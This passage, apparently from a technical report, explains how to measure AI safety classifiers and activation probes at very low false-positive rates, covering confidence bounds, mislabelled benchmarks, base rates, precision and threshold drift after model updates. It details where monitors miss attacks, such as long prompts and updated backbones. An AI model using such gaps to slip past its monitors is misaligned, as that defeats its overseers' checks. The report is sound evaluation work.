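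Many of the reversals occur between classifiers whose AUCs differ by less than about 0.02, and choosing the one with the higher AUC then usually lowers TPR by a few points. Larger reversals mostly occur between classifiers that work in different ways, such as a probe and a prompted language model, or a monitor that follows the model's decision and one that judges the text. Such classifiers make different kinds of mistakes, so their ROC curves are more likely to cross. Different training objectives can have the same effect, as in the earlier comparison of TopPush with logistic regression.

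AUC hides the size of a difference between classifiers far more often than it reverses their order. In these studies, classifiers whose AUCs differed by a few hundredths could differ in TPR by anywhere from a few percentage points to more than 50. A developer can often rely on AUC to tell which of two similar probes is better, but not whether the better one is good enough to block requests.

Even the TPRs in these studies are too optimistic for many products. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports TPR at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10%, on the grounds that even modest FPRs can make a safeguard unusable. Like the other studies, it stops at 1%, which is ten times the limit that Anthropic used on WildChat. If scores followed normal distributions of equal spread, the smoothed-AUC probe's TPR of 80% at an FPR of 1% would fall to 53% at 0.1%. The 55% and 43% from the high-stakes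 study would fall to 26% and 17%. The actual figures could be even lower if many harmless look-alikes rank near the top, and ROC curves that don't cross at FPRs above 1% may cross below it. Even the larger test sets in these studies have only 500 to 1,500 benign items, which is too few to measure TPR at FPRs much below 1%.

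## How precisely detection at a very low false-positive rate can be measured

A clear practical advantage of AUC over TPR at a very low FPR is that a small test set is enough to estimate it. With 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign items, AUC uses all one million pairs, whereas TPR at an FPR of 0.1% depends on the score of only one benign item, the highest-scoring one.

In the earlier model with normal distributions of equal spread and a true AUC of 0.99, the measured AUC would be between about 0.987 and 0.993 on 95% of test sets of this size. The true TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is 58%, but a threshold just below the highest of the 1,000 benign scores could give a TPR anywhere from 22% to 73%.

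If a developer knew that the scores followed this model, calculating the TPR from the AUC would be better than measuring it directly. AUCs of 0.987 and 0.993 correspond to TPRs of 52% and 65%, a much narrower range than direct measurement gives. But the calculation depends on the spread of the harmful scores, and in the earlier example, different spreads gave TPRs of 16% and 85% at the same AUC. Detection therefore remains uncertain even when the AUC is precise, because the assumed spread is hard to check on a small test set. The error in a directly measured TPR, by contrast, is easy to calculate.

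Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and bullying, using about 117 harmless English messages per category. For romance scams, the AUC was 0.985, with a 95% interval from 0.966 to 0.998. The service flagged none of the harmless messages, but the interval for its false-positive rate still ran from 0 to 3.2%. The upper end is 32 times the 0.1% limit that a blocking classifier might have to meet.

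### What zero false alarms can prove

If a classifier's true FPR is r, the chance that it flags none of n independent benign items is (1 − r)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when r is about 3/n. So if it flags none, we can say with 95% confidence that its FPR is at most about 3/n. This limit is higher if it flags any.

| False alarms among n benign items | Upper limit on FPR | Items needed to show at most 0.1% | Items needed to show at most 0.05% |
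|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 | 12,600 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 | 21,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17,000 | 34,000 |

The last column matters because 0.05% is the share of production traffic that the final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged.

In *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) applied the exact version of this calculation to published intrusion detectors. One detector had no false alarms on 442 benign examples, which gives an upper limit of 0.675% on its FPR. Another had 12 false alarms on 6,000 benign examples, which gives an observed FPR of 0.2% and an upper limit of 0.324%. They warn against treating 1/n, the smallest nonzero FPR that a test set with n benign examples can show, as an upper limit.

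A good classifier can easily fail a small test. A test on 3,000 benign items must produce no false alarms to show that the FPR is below 0.1%, and a classifier with a true FPR of 0.05% manages this only 22% of the time. With 17,000 items, ten false alarms are allowed, and the same classifier stays within that limit about three times in four.

The usual bootstrap cannot estimate the uncertainty in an FPR when the test set produced no false alarms, because it resamples that test set and every resample also has no false alarms. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports an FPR interval from 0.000 to 0.000 for three language models that screened between 63 and 100 benign items. The 3/n rule gives upper limits between 3% and 5% for these models. For the same reason, the bootstrap interval for AUC was 1.000 to 1.000 in Tuzhykov's gambling category, where the service ordered every pair correctly.

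### Estimating a rate takes more data than bounding it

The standard error of a small FPR, relative to the FPR itself, is about 1/√k, where k is the expected number of false alarms. A standard error of a fifth takes 25 false alarms, and at an FPR of 0.1% that means 25,000 benign items. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives the same relation as

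n ≈ 4 / (r²p)

where p is the target FPR and r is here the half-width of the 95% interval as a share of p. For r = 25%, an FPR of 0.1% takes 64,000 benign items, and an FPR of 0.01% takes 640,000.

Malware researchers, who have worked at such rates for longer, ask for more test data. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) treats a TPR at a fixed FPR as unreliable if the test set size times the FPR is below 100. *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples* (2016) warns that tests with fewer than 100,000 samples tend to underestimate FPRs between 0.001% and 0.1%. This happens because small counts of false alarms have a skewed distribution. For example, a classifier with a true FPR of 0.1% produces no false alarms in 37% of tests on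 1,000 benign items.

Llorente-Saguer used 250 harmless look-alikes, so each false alarm adds 0.4 percentage points to the FPR. A TPR at an FPR of 0.1% would therefore have to be interpolated between zero false alarms and one. On the usual staircase ROC curve, it would equal the TPR at an FPR of zero.

These calculations assume that the items are independent and that nobody adjusted the classifier or threshold after seeing the test results. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues reconstructed 24 published operating points and found that ten came from training data and four from detectors adjusted after someone had looked at the test set. They gave only hypothetical intervals for those 14. Twenty messages from one conversation contain less information than twenty from different people, so the effective number of benign items can be much smaller than the actual count.

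### Errors in the threshold and errors in the TPR

Measuring TPR at a fixed FPR requires estimating the threshold from benign items and then the share of harmful items that score above it. The second estimate is easier. With 1,000 harmful items and a TPR near 58%, the 95% interval extends about 3 percentage points to either side. If a classifier catches all of n attacks, its TPR is at least 1 − 3/n with 95% confidence, so catching 300 out of 300 is enough to show a TPR of at least 99%.

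Testing on more attacks does not reduce the error in the threshold. The next table uses the same normal model, with a true TPR of 58% at an FPR of 0.1%. In each row, the threshold flags exactly 0.1% of the benign test items.

| Benign items | True FPR at that threshold, 95% range | True TPR at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003%–0.37% | 22%–73% |
| 10,000 | 0.05%–0.17% | 50%–64% |
| 25,000 | 0.06%–0.14% | 53%–62% |
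| 100,000 | 0.08%–0.12% | 55%–60% |

A confidence interval calculated only from the harmful items leaves out this error. With 1,000 benign items, a developer could report a TPR of 73%, plus or minus 3 points, for a classifier whose true TPR is 58% at an FPR of 0.1%.

Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier malware studies had chosen the threshold on the test set itself, which hid the threshold error because the measured FPR then equals the target by construction. They instead chose thresholds on separate validation data and compared TPRs at the resulting FPRs. The two procedures' results differed by more than 30% in some cases, and the difference generally grew as the FPR fell.

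The separate data must also be large. *MEMSAD* (2026), a paper on attacks on the stored memory of AI agents, bounds the probability of a given error in FPR. The bound adds a term for the test set to a term for the calibration set, the benign items used to set the threshold. With 200 calibration items and a tolerated error of one percentage point, the calibration term alone is almost 2, so the bound is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

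Berlin uses a larger dataset of credit-card transactions. It set the thresholds on about 60,000 legitimate transactions and tested them on another 139,315. The threshold for an FPR of 0.01% flagged 13 of these, or 0.0093%. That is only 7% below the target, but the 95% interval runs from 0.005% to 0.016%, so the close match was partly luck. At an FPR of 0.1%, the classifier caught 83% of fraud. The test included only 241 fraudulent transactions, so the interval for that TPR is roughly 78% to 87%.

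### Attacks in the benign test set

Wrong labels cause trouble in testing as well as in training. If a share m of the "benign" test items are really attacks, and the classifier flags them as often as other attacks, then

measured FPR = (1 − m) × FPR + m × TPR

If 0.2% of the test examples labeled benign are actually harmful, a classifier that has a TPR of 80% and never flags a benign example still has a measured FPR of 0.16%. More test data with the same rate of labeling errors would not lower this figure.

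Suppose 20 of the 10,000 items labeled benign in a test set are actually attacks, and a perfect classifier ranks every attack above every harmless item. At a measured FPR of 0.1%, only ten of the 10,000 may exceed the threshold, so the threshold has to fall in the middle of the attacks' scores. The measured TPR is then about 50%, although the classifier makes no mistakes. The measured AUC is still 0.999, so the labeling errors affect AUC much less than TPR in this example.

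Such labeling errors are common enough to matter. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a small guard model, lists prompts labeled safe in public benchmarks, including a request to find a hit man and a plan to hide in a bathroom and steal everything after people leave. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) found a request for software to hijack a vehicle's control system among records labeled benign. In *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (2026), 9 of 30 sampled false positives were correct detections with wrong labels.

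A good classifier gives high scores to attacks mislabelled as harmless, so wrong labels are concentrated among its apparent mistakes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) describes the same effect in image recognition. Human checks suggest that 36% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that models tend to misclassify.

Checking the highest-scoring benign items therefore fixes a test set with as little work as it does a training set. In a set of 25,000 benign items, only the top 250 affect the ROC curve at FPRs up to 1%. In the example with 20 attacks, reading the top 100 items and removing the attacks would raise the measured TPR from 50% to 100%.

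Rechecking only the false alarms biases the audit, because any corrections can only make the classifier look better. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used a fairer procedure to check an automated judge of jailbroken answers. Reviewers relabelled all 84 disagreements between the judge and the original human labels, without seeing either verdict. Two of the 10 apparent false positives were real jailbreaks, and 16 of the 74 apparent misses were not jailbreaks. When comparing several classifiers, reviewers should read the highest-scoring items labelled benign from each one, because auditing only one classifier would give it an advantage.

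Reviewers also need a written rule for what counts as harmful. *GLiGuard* treats the question "How much is a fatal dose?" as probably mislabelled, but a nurse or a worried parent could ask it. If reviewers remove every harmless item that looks suspicious, they remove the items that cause false alarms in use, and the measured FPR will be too low.

### Logarithmic axes and log-space AUC

Plotting the ROC curve with a logarithmic FPR axis, as the *PSA* post recommended, gives the range from 0.1% to 1% the same width as 10% to 100%. Such an axis cannot show an FPR of zero. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) leaves those points out of its logarithmic plot of a membership inference attack. Readers may also trust a part of the curve that is based on only two or three items. To guard against this, Berlin adds a vertical line at the lowest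 FPR that the calibration set can resolve.

Researchers who want a single number can average TPR over a range of low FPRs, which makes the result less dependent on any one benign item. Partial AUC does this, but it gives most of its weight to the upper end of the range. Log-space AUC spreads the weight evenly over the logarithm of the FPR:

log-space AUC = (1 / ln(b/a)) ∫ₐᵇ TPR(u) du/u = ½ ∫₋₃⁻¹ TPR(10ˣ) dx

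The second form applies to the usual range, from a = 10⁻³ to b = 10⁻¹. In that form, x is the base-10 logarithm of the FPR. It runs from −3 to −1, so each factor of ten in the FPR gets half the weight.

| FPR range | Weight in AUC | Weight in partial AUC up to 10% | Weight in log-space AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 0 |
| 0.1%–1% | 0.9% | 9% | 50% |
| 1%–10% | 9% | 90% | 50% |
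| Above 10% | 90% | 0 | 0 |

A perfect classifier has a log-space AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has about 0.02. The three classifiers with different spreads that all have an AUC of 0.99 have log-space AUCs of about 0.66, 0.81 and 0.92, so this measure separates them clearly.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used log-space AUC in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog, to evaluate low-compute detectors of bioweapons requests that reuse the monitored model's own computations. They considered ordinary AUC unreliable at low FPRs and TPR at a single FPR too noisy. Part of the noise came from training, so they also averaged the scores of trained models over three orderings of the training data. A classifier made by retraining only the last layer of a large model came close to a fully retrained one on log-space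 AUC, although its loss on validation data was much higher.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, April 2026) adopted log-space AUC for the same reasons. The paper's probe averages the eight most suspicious windows of an exchange, so that a single technical term can't trigger a flag. On two biology test sets with a Llama model, the probe's mean AUC was 0.982, compared with 0.958 for the rolling attention probe from the Gemini research. The mean log-space AUCs were much further apart, at 0.82 and 0.56.

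Log-space AUC can't make up for a shortage of benign examples, though. One of the biology sets has 11,000 benign conversations, so an FPR of 0.1% allows 11 false alarms. The chemistry sets have between 50 and 974 benign items each. In the smallest, a single false alarm means an FPR of 2%, and FPRs from 0.1% to 2% make up 65% of the logarithmic range. Almost two thirds of that set's score therefore comes from the TPR at zero false alarms, where the highest-scoring benign prompt sets the threshold. The chemistry average counts every set equally. With the Llama model, He and colleagues' probe averaged 81.7% and Anthropic's softmax-weighted probe 78.9%, and about a third of that lead came from the set with 50 benign items.

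The range is also a little too high for a classifier that blocks, because a limit of 0.1% is at its lower edge and a limit of 0.05% is below it. Log-space AUC suits comparisons between research prototypes, where TPR at a single FPR would be too noisy. For a product with a fixed limit, collecting more benign items and measuring TPR at that limit is better.

### What a developer should report

Llorente-Saguer recommends reporting TPR at the lowest FPR that the benign data allow, and stating where those data come from. The source matters as much as the number of examples, since the FPR on 25,000 recipe questions is a poor guide to the FPR on chemists' questions. If several items come from the same user or conversation, the report should also give the number of users or conversations. The medical imaging study handled a similar problem by resampling whole patient cases instead of single images.

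A report should state which data determined the threshold and whether the developer fixed it before testing. It should also give confidence intervals for both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. The Clopper–Pearson and Wilson methods work for small counts, including zero, where the bootstrap gives an interval of zero width. If the classifier's answers vary between runs, the test should be run more than once. In Tuzhykov's three runs, 3.2% of all cases received a different decision at least once, and a change of that size among benign items would be 32 times as large as an FPR of 0.1%.

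The lowest FPR that a test can support depends on whether the claim is an upper limit or an estimate. With n benign items, the lowest upper limit a test can establish is 3/n, and only if there are no false alarms. An estimate with a standard error of one fifth of its value is possible only down to an FPR of about 25/n. For 40,000 benign items, the lowest upper limit is 0.0075%, and the lowest FPR that can be estimated with that precision is about 0.06%.

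A hypothetical report that meets these requirements could read: "We set the threshold on 50,000 benign exchanges and fixed it before testing. The classifier flagged 28 of 40,000 other benign exchanges, sampled from different users in the same month, after a blind check of the 400 with the highest scores. The FPR is 0.07% (95% interval 0.05% to 0.10%). The classifier caught 412 of 600 attacks, a TPR of 69% (65% to 72%). We make no estimate for FPRs below 0.06%."

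## Base rates and the share of flags that are correct

The share of a classifier's flags that are correct, called its precision, depends on the base rate as well as on the TPR and FPR. The base rate is usually far lower in real traffic than in a test set.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

If the base rate is p, the harmful items that the classifier flags make up a share p × TPR of all traffic, and the benign items that it flags make up a share (1 − p) × FPR. Bayes' rule divides the first share by the sum of the two:

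precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which ten are harmful, and two classifiers each catch nine of the ten. The first has an FPR of 0.05% and wrongly flags about 500 benign exchanges, so about 9 of its 509 flags are correct, a precision of 1.8%. The second has an FPR of 1% and wrongly flags about 10,000, so its precision is 0.09%. The table gives their precision at other base rates.

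| Base rate | Precision at 0.05% FPR | Precision at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 1% | 95% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 64% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 15% | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 1.8% | 0.09% |

On a balanced test set, the two classifiers look almost equally good. Each one's AUC is the same in every row.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR

The last factor, the likelihood ratio of a flag, is 1,800 for the first classifier and 90 for the second. If ten in a million exchanges are harmful, this ratio would have to be 99,999 for half of the flags to be correct. A classifier with a TPR of 90% could then make only nine false flags per million exchanges.

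*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies the same formula to the tools that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent crime before trial. At a base rate of 3%, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of 32 to be right half the time, and Pollanen estimates that existing tools reach only 2 to 6. In data from Broward County, Florida, one such tool had a likelihood ratio of 4.3 and a precision of 47%, but this was under a broad definition of violent crime that gave a base rate of 17.3%. At a base rate of 3%, the same ratio would give a precision of 12%.

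Pollanen also gives approximate precisions for a tool with an AUC of 0.70, which are about 70% at a base rate of 50%, 25% at 10% and 10% at 3%. These figures imply that the threshold gets somewhat stricter as the base rate falls. If the threshold stayed where it gives 70%, precision would be only 21% at a base rate of 10% and 7% at 3%. Recalibrating the scores to match observed frequencies wouldn't help, because it doesn't change who ranks above whom.

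### Precision at assumed base rates

A developer who doesn't know the base rate can calculate precision for several plausible ones. Tuzhykov did this for base rates of 1%, 5% and 10% in the audit of a commercial text-safety service. The calculation uses the lower confidence limit for TPR and the upper one for FPR, so the results in the last three columns are pessimistic.

| Category | AUC | Precision on the balanced test set | At 1% | At 5% | At 10% |
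|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 0.952 | 95.7% | 8% | 32% | 50% |
| Recruitment of money mules | 0.997 | 98.2% | 13% | 43% | 62% |
| Romance scams | 0.985 | 100% | 20% | 57% | 73% |

The detector for money mules, people who move stolen money for criminals, has a higher AUC than the romance scam detector but lower precision in all the other columns. The observed rates for social engineering, without the pessimistic adjustment, give a precision of 18% at a base rate of 1%.

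A company hired by the vendor paid for the audit. Language models wrote all the test messages, and most of the harmless ones closely resemble harmful ones, so precision could be better in ordinary traffic. But a base rate of 1% is very high for many kinds of misuse. At a base rate of 0.01%, the same pessimistic rates for romance scams give a precision of 0.2%.

### Estimates of how common misuse is

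Published estimates for chatbot traffic measure different things. *ShareChat* (2025) found toxic user messages in 6.8% to 9.7% of shared conversations, depending on the detector. Toxicity here includes rudeness and obscenity, so these figures are a poor measure of misuse. Knostic, a company that studied conversations people had chosen to publish, found sensitive material in 0.94% of them and one successful jailbreak, or about 0.007%. People who misuse a chatbot have good reason not to publish the conversation, so the true rate of jailbreaks could be much higher.

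OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often signs of distress, rather than misuse, appear in actual traffic. About 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and about 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures considerably. For example, if the true base rate is 0.001%, a classifier with an FPR of 0.05% and a TPR of 90% flags 0.051% of traffic, about fifty times the true rate. Recovering the true rate from the flagged share would require knowing the FPR to within a thousandth of a percentage point.

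A search by Anthropic shows how rare confirmed misuse can be. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's bioweapon-blocking classifiers didn't run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had used these platforms, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read those 62 and found no clear misuse, although a handful could have served both harmful and harmless purposes.

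That is about one remaining flag per two million exchanges, and apparently none was a real attack. The result suggests obvious misuse was extremely rare on these platforms. It doesn't establish the base rate, because nobody knows how many attacks Sonnet 5 missed, and contractors may behave differently from the public.

### What a production flag rate reveals

An operator can measure the flag rate without labelling anything, but it includes both correct and false flags. By the earlier formula for unlabeled traffic, the FPR is at most the flag rate divided by 1 − p, which is close to the flag rate when attacks are rare. For the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, this limit is about 0.05%. The FPR was at least 0.049% if ten queries in a million were attacks, but it could have been as low as 0.02% if 300 in a million were.

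Correct flags can't outnumber attacks, so precision is at most the base rate divided by the flag rate. At a flag rate of 0.05%, that limit is 2% for ten attacks in a million and 60% for 300.

The same reasoning applies to thresholds set on WildChat. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) notes that real traffic such as WildChat contains genuine jailbreaks. A classifier that refuses 0.1% of WildChat may therefore have an FPR somewhat below 0.1%.

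A flag rate is no evidence that the classifier catches attacks. A program that flagged 0.05% of exchanges at random would have the same flag rate as Anthropic's system and miss 99.95% of attacks. OpenAI acknowledged that some content it should have blocked got through, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity, and such misses don't raise the flag rate. Reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges would reveal few misses, because in the example with ten harmful exchanges in a million, only one of the 999,491 unflagged exchanges is harmful. To measure how many attacks the classifier catches, the operator needs to test it on a separate set of known attacks.

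The flag rate can also rise without any increase in misuse. Anthropic found that its nuclear weapons classifier had wrongly flagged conversations about events in the Middle East. More people were discussing nuclear weapons because of the news.

### The dispute over the precision–recall curve

Operators care about precision, so many researchers recommend replacing AUC with the area under the precision–recall curve when positives are rare. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) is a much-cited argument for this curve. *VAE-Inf* (2026) repeats the argument that AUC may barely change even when a classifier gets much better at detecting the rare class.

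McDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that shows exactly how the two areas differ. Take the score t of each harmful item in turn as the threshold, and average over all harmful items:

AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

precision–recall area = 1 − (1 − p) × average of FPR(t) / flag rate(t)

AUC gives every false alarm the same weight. The area under the precision–recall curve divides the false-positive rate at each threshold by the share of items flagged, so a given false-positive rate counts more when the threshold flags few items. The earlier ranking of ten exchanges illustrates this.

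| Ranking | AUC | Precision–recall area |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| After the swap near the top | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| After the swap near the bottom | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Original, with ten copies of each benign exchange | 0.80 | 0.53 |

The swap near the top raises the precision–recall area by 0.05, and the one near the bottom raises it by less than 0.02. McDermott and colleagues recommend the precision–recall area when false positives are especially harmful and fairness between groups is not a concern.

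McDermott and colleagues object to choosing the precision–recall area merely because the classes are unbalanced. In early cancer screening, for example, few patients have cancer, but a missed case is worse than a false alarm. The most serious mistakes are therefore low scores for patients who have cancer, and the precision–recall area gives these little weight. The researchers searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that call the precision–recall area better for unbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

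AUC can hide large improvements, as *VAE-Inf* argues, because it gives low FPRs little weight. This happens on balanced data too, so *VAE-Inf* is wrong to attribute it to class imbalance. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) simulated two classifiers that AUC didn't distinguish, although one was much better near the top of the ranking. The area under the precision–recall curve distinguished them, but so did partial AUC up to an FPR of 10%, which stayed the same when the base rate changed.

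The last row of the table shows why that stability matters. Copying the benign exchanges lowers the precision–recall area from 0.84 to 0.53, although the classifier is no worse. At one point on the ROC curve in Richardson and colleagues' simulation, precision fell from 87% to 39% when the number of negatives per positive rose from 9 to 99. They tried to correct the area by subtracting the base rate, dividing by it and rescaling the result, but none of these worked because the effect of the base rate depends on the shape of the classifier's curve. Precision–recall areas from benchmarks with different base rates therefore can't be compared.

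Even with a realistic base rate, the area under the precision-recall curve mostly measures detection at FPRs far below the one at which a blocking classifier runs. If ten exchanges in a million are attacks, an attack that the classifier catches only once the FPR reaches 0.05% adds at most 2% as much to the area as it would if caught at an FPR of zero.

McDermott and colleagues also prove that the precision–recall area can favour groups with a higher base rate. In simulations with two groups, whose base rates were 5% and 1%, choosing changes by this area mainly improved the ranking within the 5% group, while choosing by AUC improved both groups about equally. Results on real data were mixed, but the effect was clearer where base rates differed more. If attacks are much more common in cybersecurity than in biology, choosing a safety classifier for both by precision–recall area could neglect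 biology.

### When low precision is acceptable

A precision of 1.8% means about 56 wrong flags for every attack caught. If a flag only causes a refusal, running the classifier is worthwhile as long as a successful attack is more than 56 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Most people would probably accept 56 wrong refusals to stop one attack that seeks help with a biological weapon. At an FPR of 1%, there would be about 1,100 wrong refusals for every attack caught. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* tells users whose message the filters blocked that false positives can occur.

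If a flag leads to a ban, the classifier with an FPR of 0.05% could ban up to 500 harmless users for every million exchanges while removing at most nine attackers. In a similar calculation for courts, Pollanen finds that with a likelihood ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3%, judges who followed the label would detain nine people to prevent one violent offence. Pollanen recommends against using such labels for high-confidence detention decisions when precision is below 20%. A ban is much less serious than detention, so an operator could reasonably accept a lower precision, but the classifier's 1.8% is hard to defend.

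A second check can raise precision before anyone suffers serious consequences. Suppose it catches 90% of the attacks that reach it and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless exchanges. About eight of the nine correct flags and five of the 500 false flags remain, so precision rises to 62%. However, the harmless exchanges that reach the second check resembled attacks closely enough for the first check to flag them, so the second may wrongly confirm more than 1%. If it wrongly confirms 20%, 100 false flags remain and precision is only about 7%.

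An operator can also count flags per user, which helps because attackers often try many times. The base rate may also be higher among users than among messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, seven times the share of messages that did. The next table assumes a million harmless users who send 100 exchanges each, and ten attackers who each make ten harmful requests. Each harmless exchange has a 0.05% chance of being flagged and each harmful one a 90% chance, independently of the others. In the last row, 1,000 of the harmless users are specialists, such as virologists, whose exchanges each have a 5% chance of being flagged instead.

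| Rule | Attackers identified | Harmless users identified | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one flag | 10 | 48,800 | 0.02% |
| At least three flags | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| At least three flags, with 1,000 specialists | 10 | 900 | 1.1% |

Requiring three flags before banning a user removes nearly all accidental false alarms, but most of the banned users would be specialists whose ordinary work repeatedly triggers the classifier. Counting flags also works badly against attackers who spread their requests over several accounts, and it can't undo a harmful answer that the user has already received. Operators therefore still need to block individual exchanges, and someone should read what the user asked before deciding on a ban.

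## Why a threshold set on test data gives a different false-positive rate in deployment

A threshold is a fixed number on the classifier's score scale. If the scores shift after the developer chooses it, the error rates change, but AUC may stay the same because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a threshold of 3.09 gives an FPR of 0.1%. If every score, harmful or benign, then rises by 0.5, the order and AUC stay the same, but benign items that used to score above 2.59 now exceed the threshold, and the FPR rises to 0.48%. Multiplying all the original scores by 1.2 would have about the same effect.

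The stricter the threshold, the larger the relative change.

| FPR when the developer set the threshold | FPR after all scores rise by 0.5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 2.5 times |
| 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 times |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 4.8 times |
| 0.01% | 0.064% | 6.4 times |

Scores can also drift downwards, which is harder to notice because users don't complain about missing refusals. In the earlier model with equal spreads and an AUC of 0.99, if all scores fall by 0.5 standard deviations, the FPR drops from 0.1% to 0.017% and the TPR from 58% to 38%.

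### Thresholds after a model update

A probe reads another model's activations, so its scores can change whenever the developer updates that model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect for 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe on the original model, set its threshold for an FPR of 1%, and then used the same probe and threshold on the updated model. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons, four of which are in the table.

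| Update | AUC before and after | FPR, relative to before | TPR before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base model to chat model | 0.917, 0.911 | 17 times | 40%, 79% |
| OLMo 2, base model to first chat stage | 0.973, 0.976 | 5.9 times | 71%, 90% |
| Tulu 3, last training stage | 0.987, 0.987 | 0.9 times | 83%, 81% |
| Mistral 7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.978, 0.973 | 0.06 times | 74%, 37% |

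In the first row, the average FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The 17 is an average of ratios over many random splits of the benign prompts. Across all 18 comparisons, the FPR at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, while AUC never changed by more than 0.006. Most of the large increases came from turning a base model into a chat model. Updates between chat models usually raised the FPR less, but the two groups also differed in how the probe read the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

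*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning often makes a probe unreliable, but storing the model's weights at lower precision mostly doesn't. The information the probe needs usually survives, but it no longer lies along the direction the probe measures. Shire and Kim applied that study's AUC-based criteria to their own 18 comparisons, and none counted as a failure.

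The drift they measured was mostly a combination of the shift and stretch described above. Changes in the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores predicted the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of 63 comparisons. The change in the mean alone did so in 73%.

### Benign traffic that differs from the test set

Scores also change when users' requests differ from those in the test data. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On real users' prompts from ToxicChat, one detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of benign prompts, depending on the monitored model. Chance variation from using only 200 prompts could explain an FPR of up to about 9%, but not 11.6% or more. On WildChat, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model had an FPR above 5%.

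Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the FPR close to 5%, but on one model the detector's average TPR over the 12 attack families fell from 96.5% to 57%. The 96.5% TPR with the first threshold had depended on flagging far too many benign prompts. For one of those families, the TPR rose from 11% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, so a small change in the FPR could determine whether the detector catches nearly all of these attacks or very few.

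Technical vocabulary can also raise the FPR. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. The guard model Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. For detectors of AI-written code, the FPR can vary by programming language. In *From Tokens to Files* (2026), a detector with a threshold meant to give an FPR of 1% flagged 0.16% of human-written Go files and 1.42% of human-written PHP files.

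Long prompts caused the most extreme failure among the Gemini probes, when the MultiMax probe flagged 82% of harmless ones. A simple calculation shows how length alone can do this. Suppose a probe that uses the highest score flags 0.1% of benign prompts with 1,000 tokens, and each further block of 1,000 tokens is an independent chance of a false alarm. For a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the FPR is then

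1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 59%

The plain attention probe avoids this problem by averaging over tokens, but it missed most attacks in long prompts. When Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe on long prompts as well, it missed only 1.3% of these attacks at an FPR of 1.2%, but training took 22 times the resources. A linear probe that used the highest moving average flagged 17% of short harmless security questions and 75% of harmless multi-turn security conversations, though the set of conversations was small.

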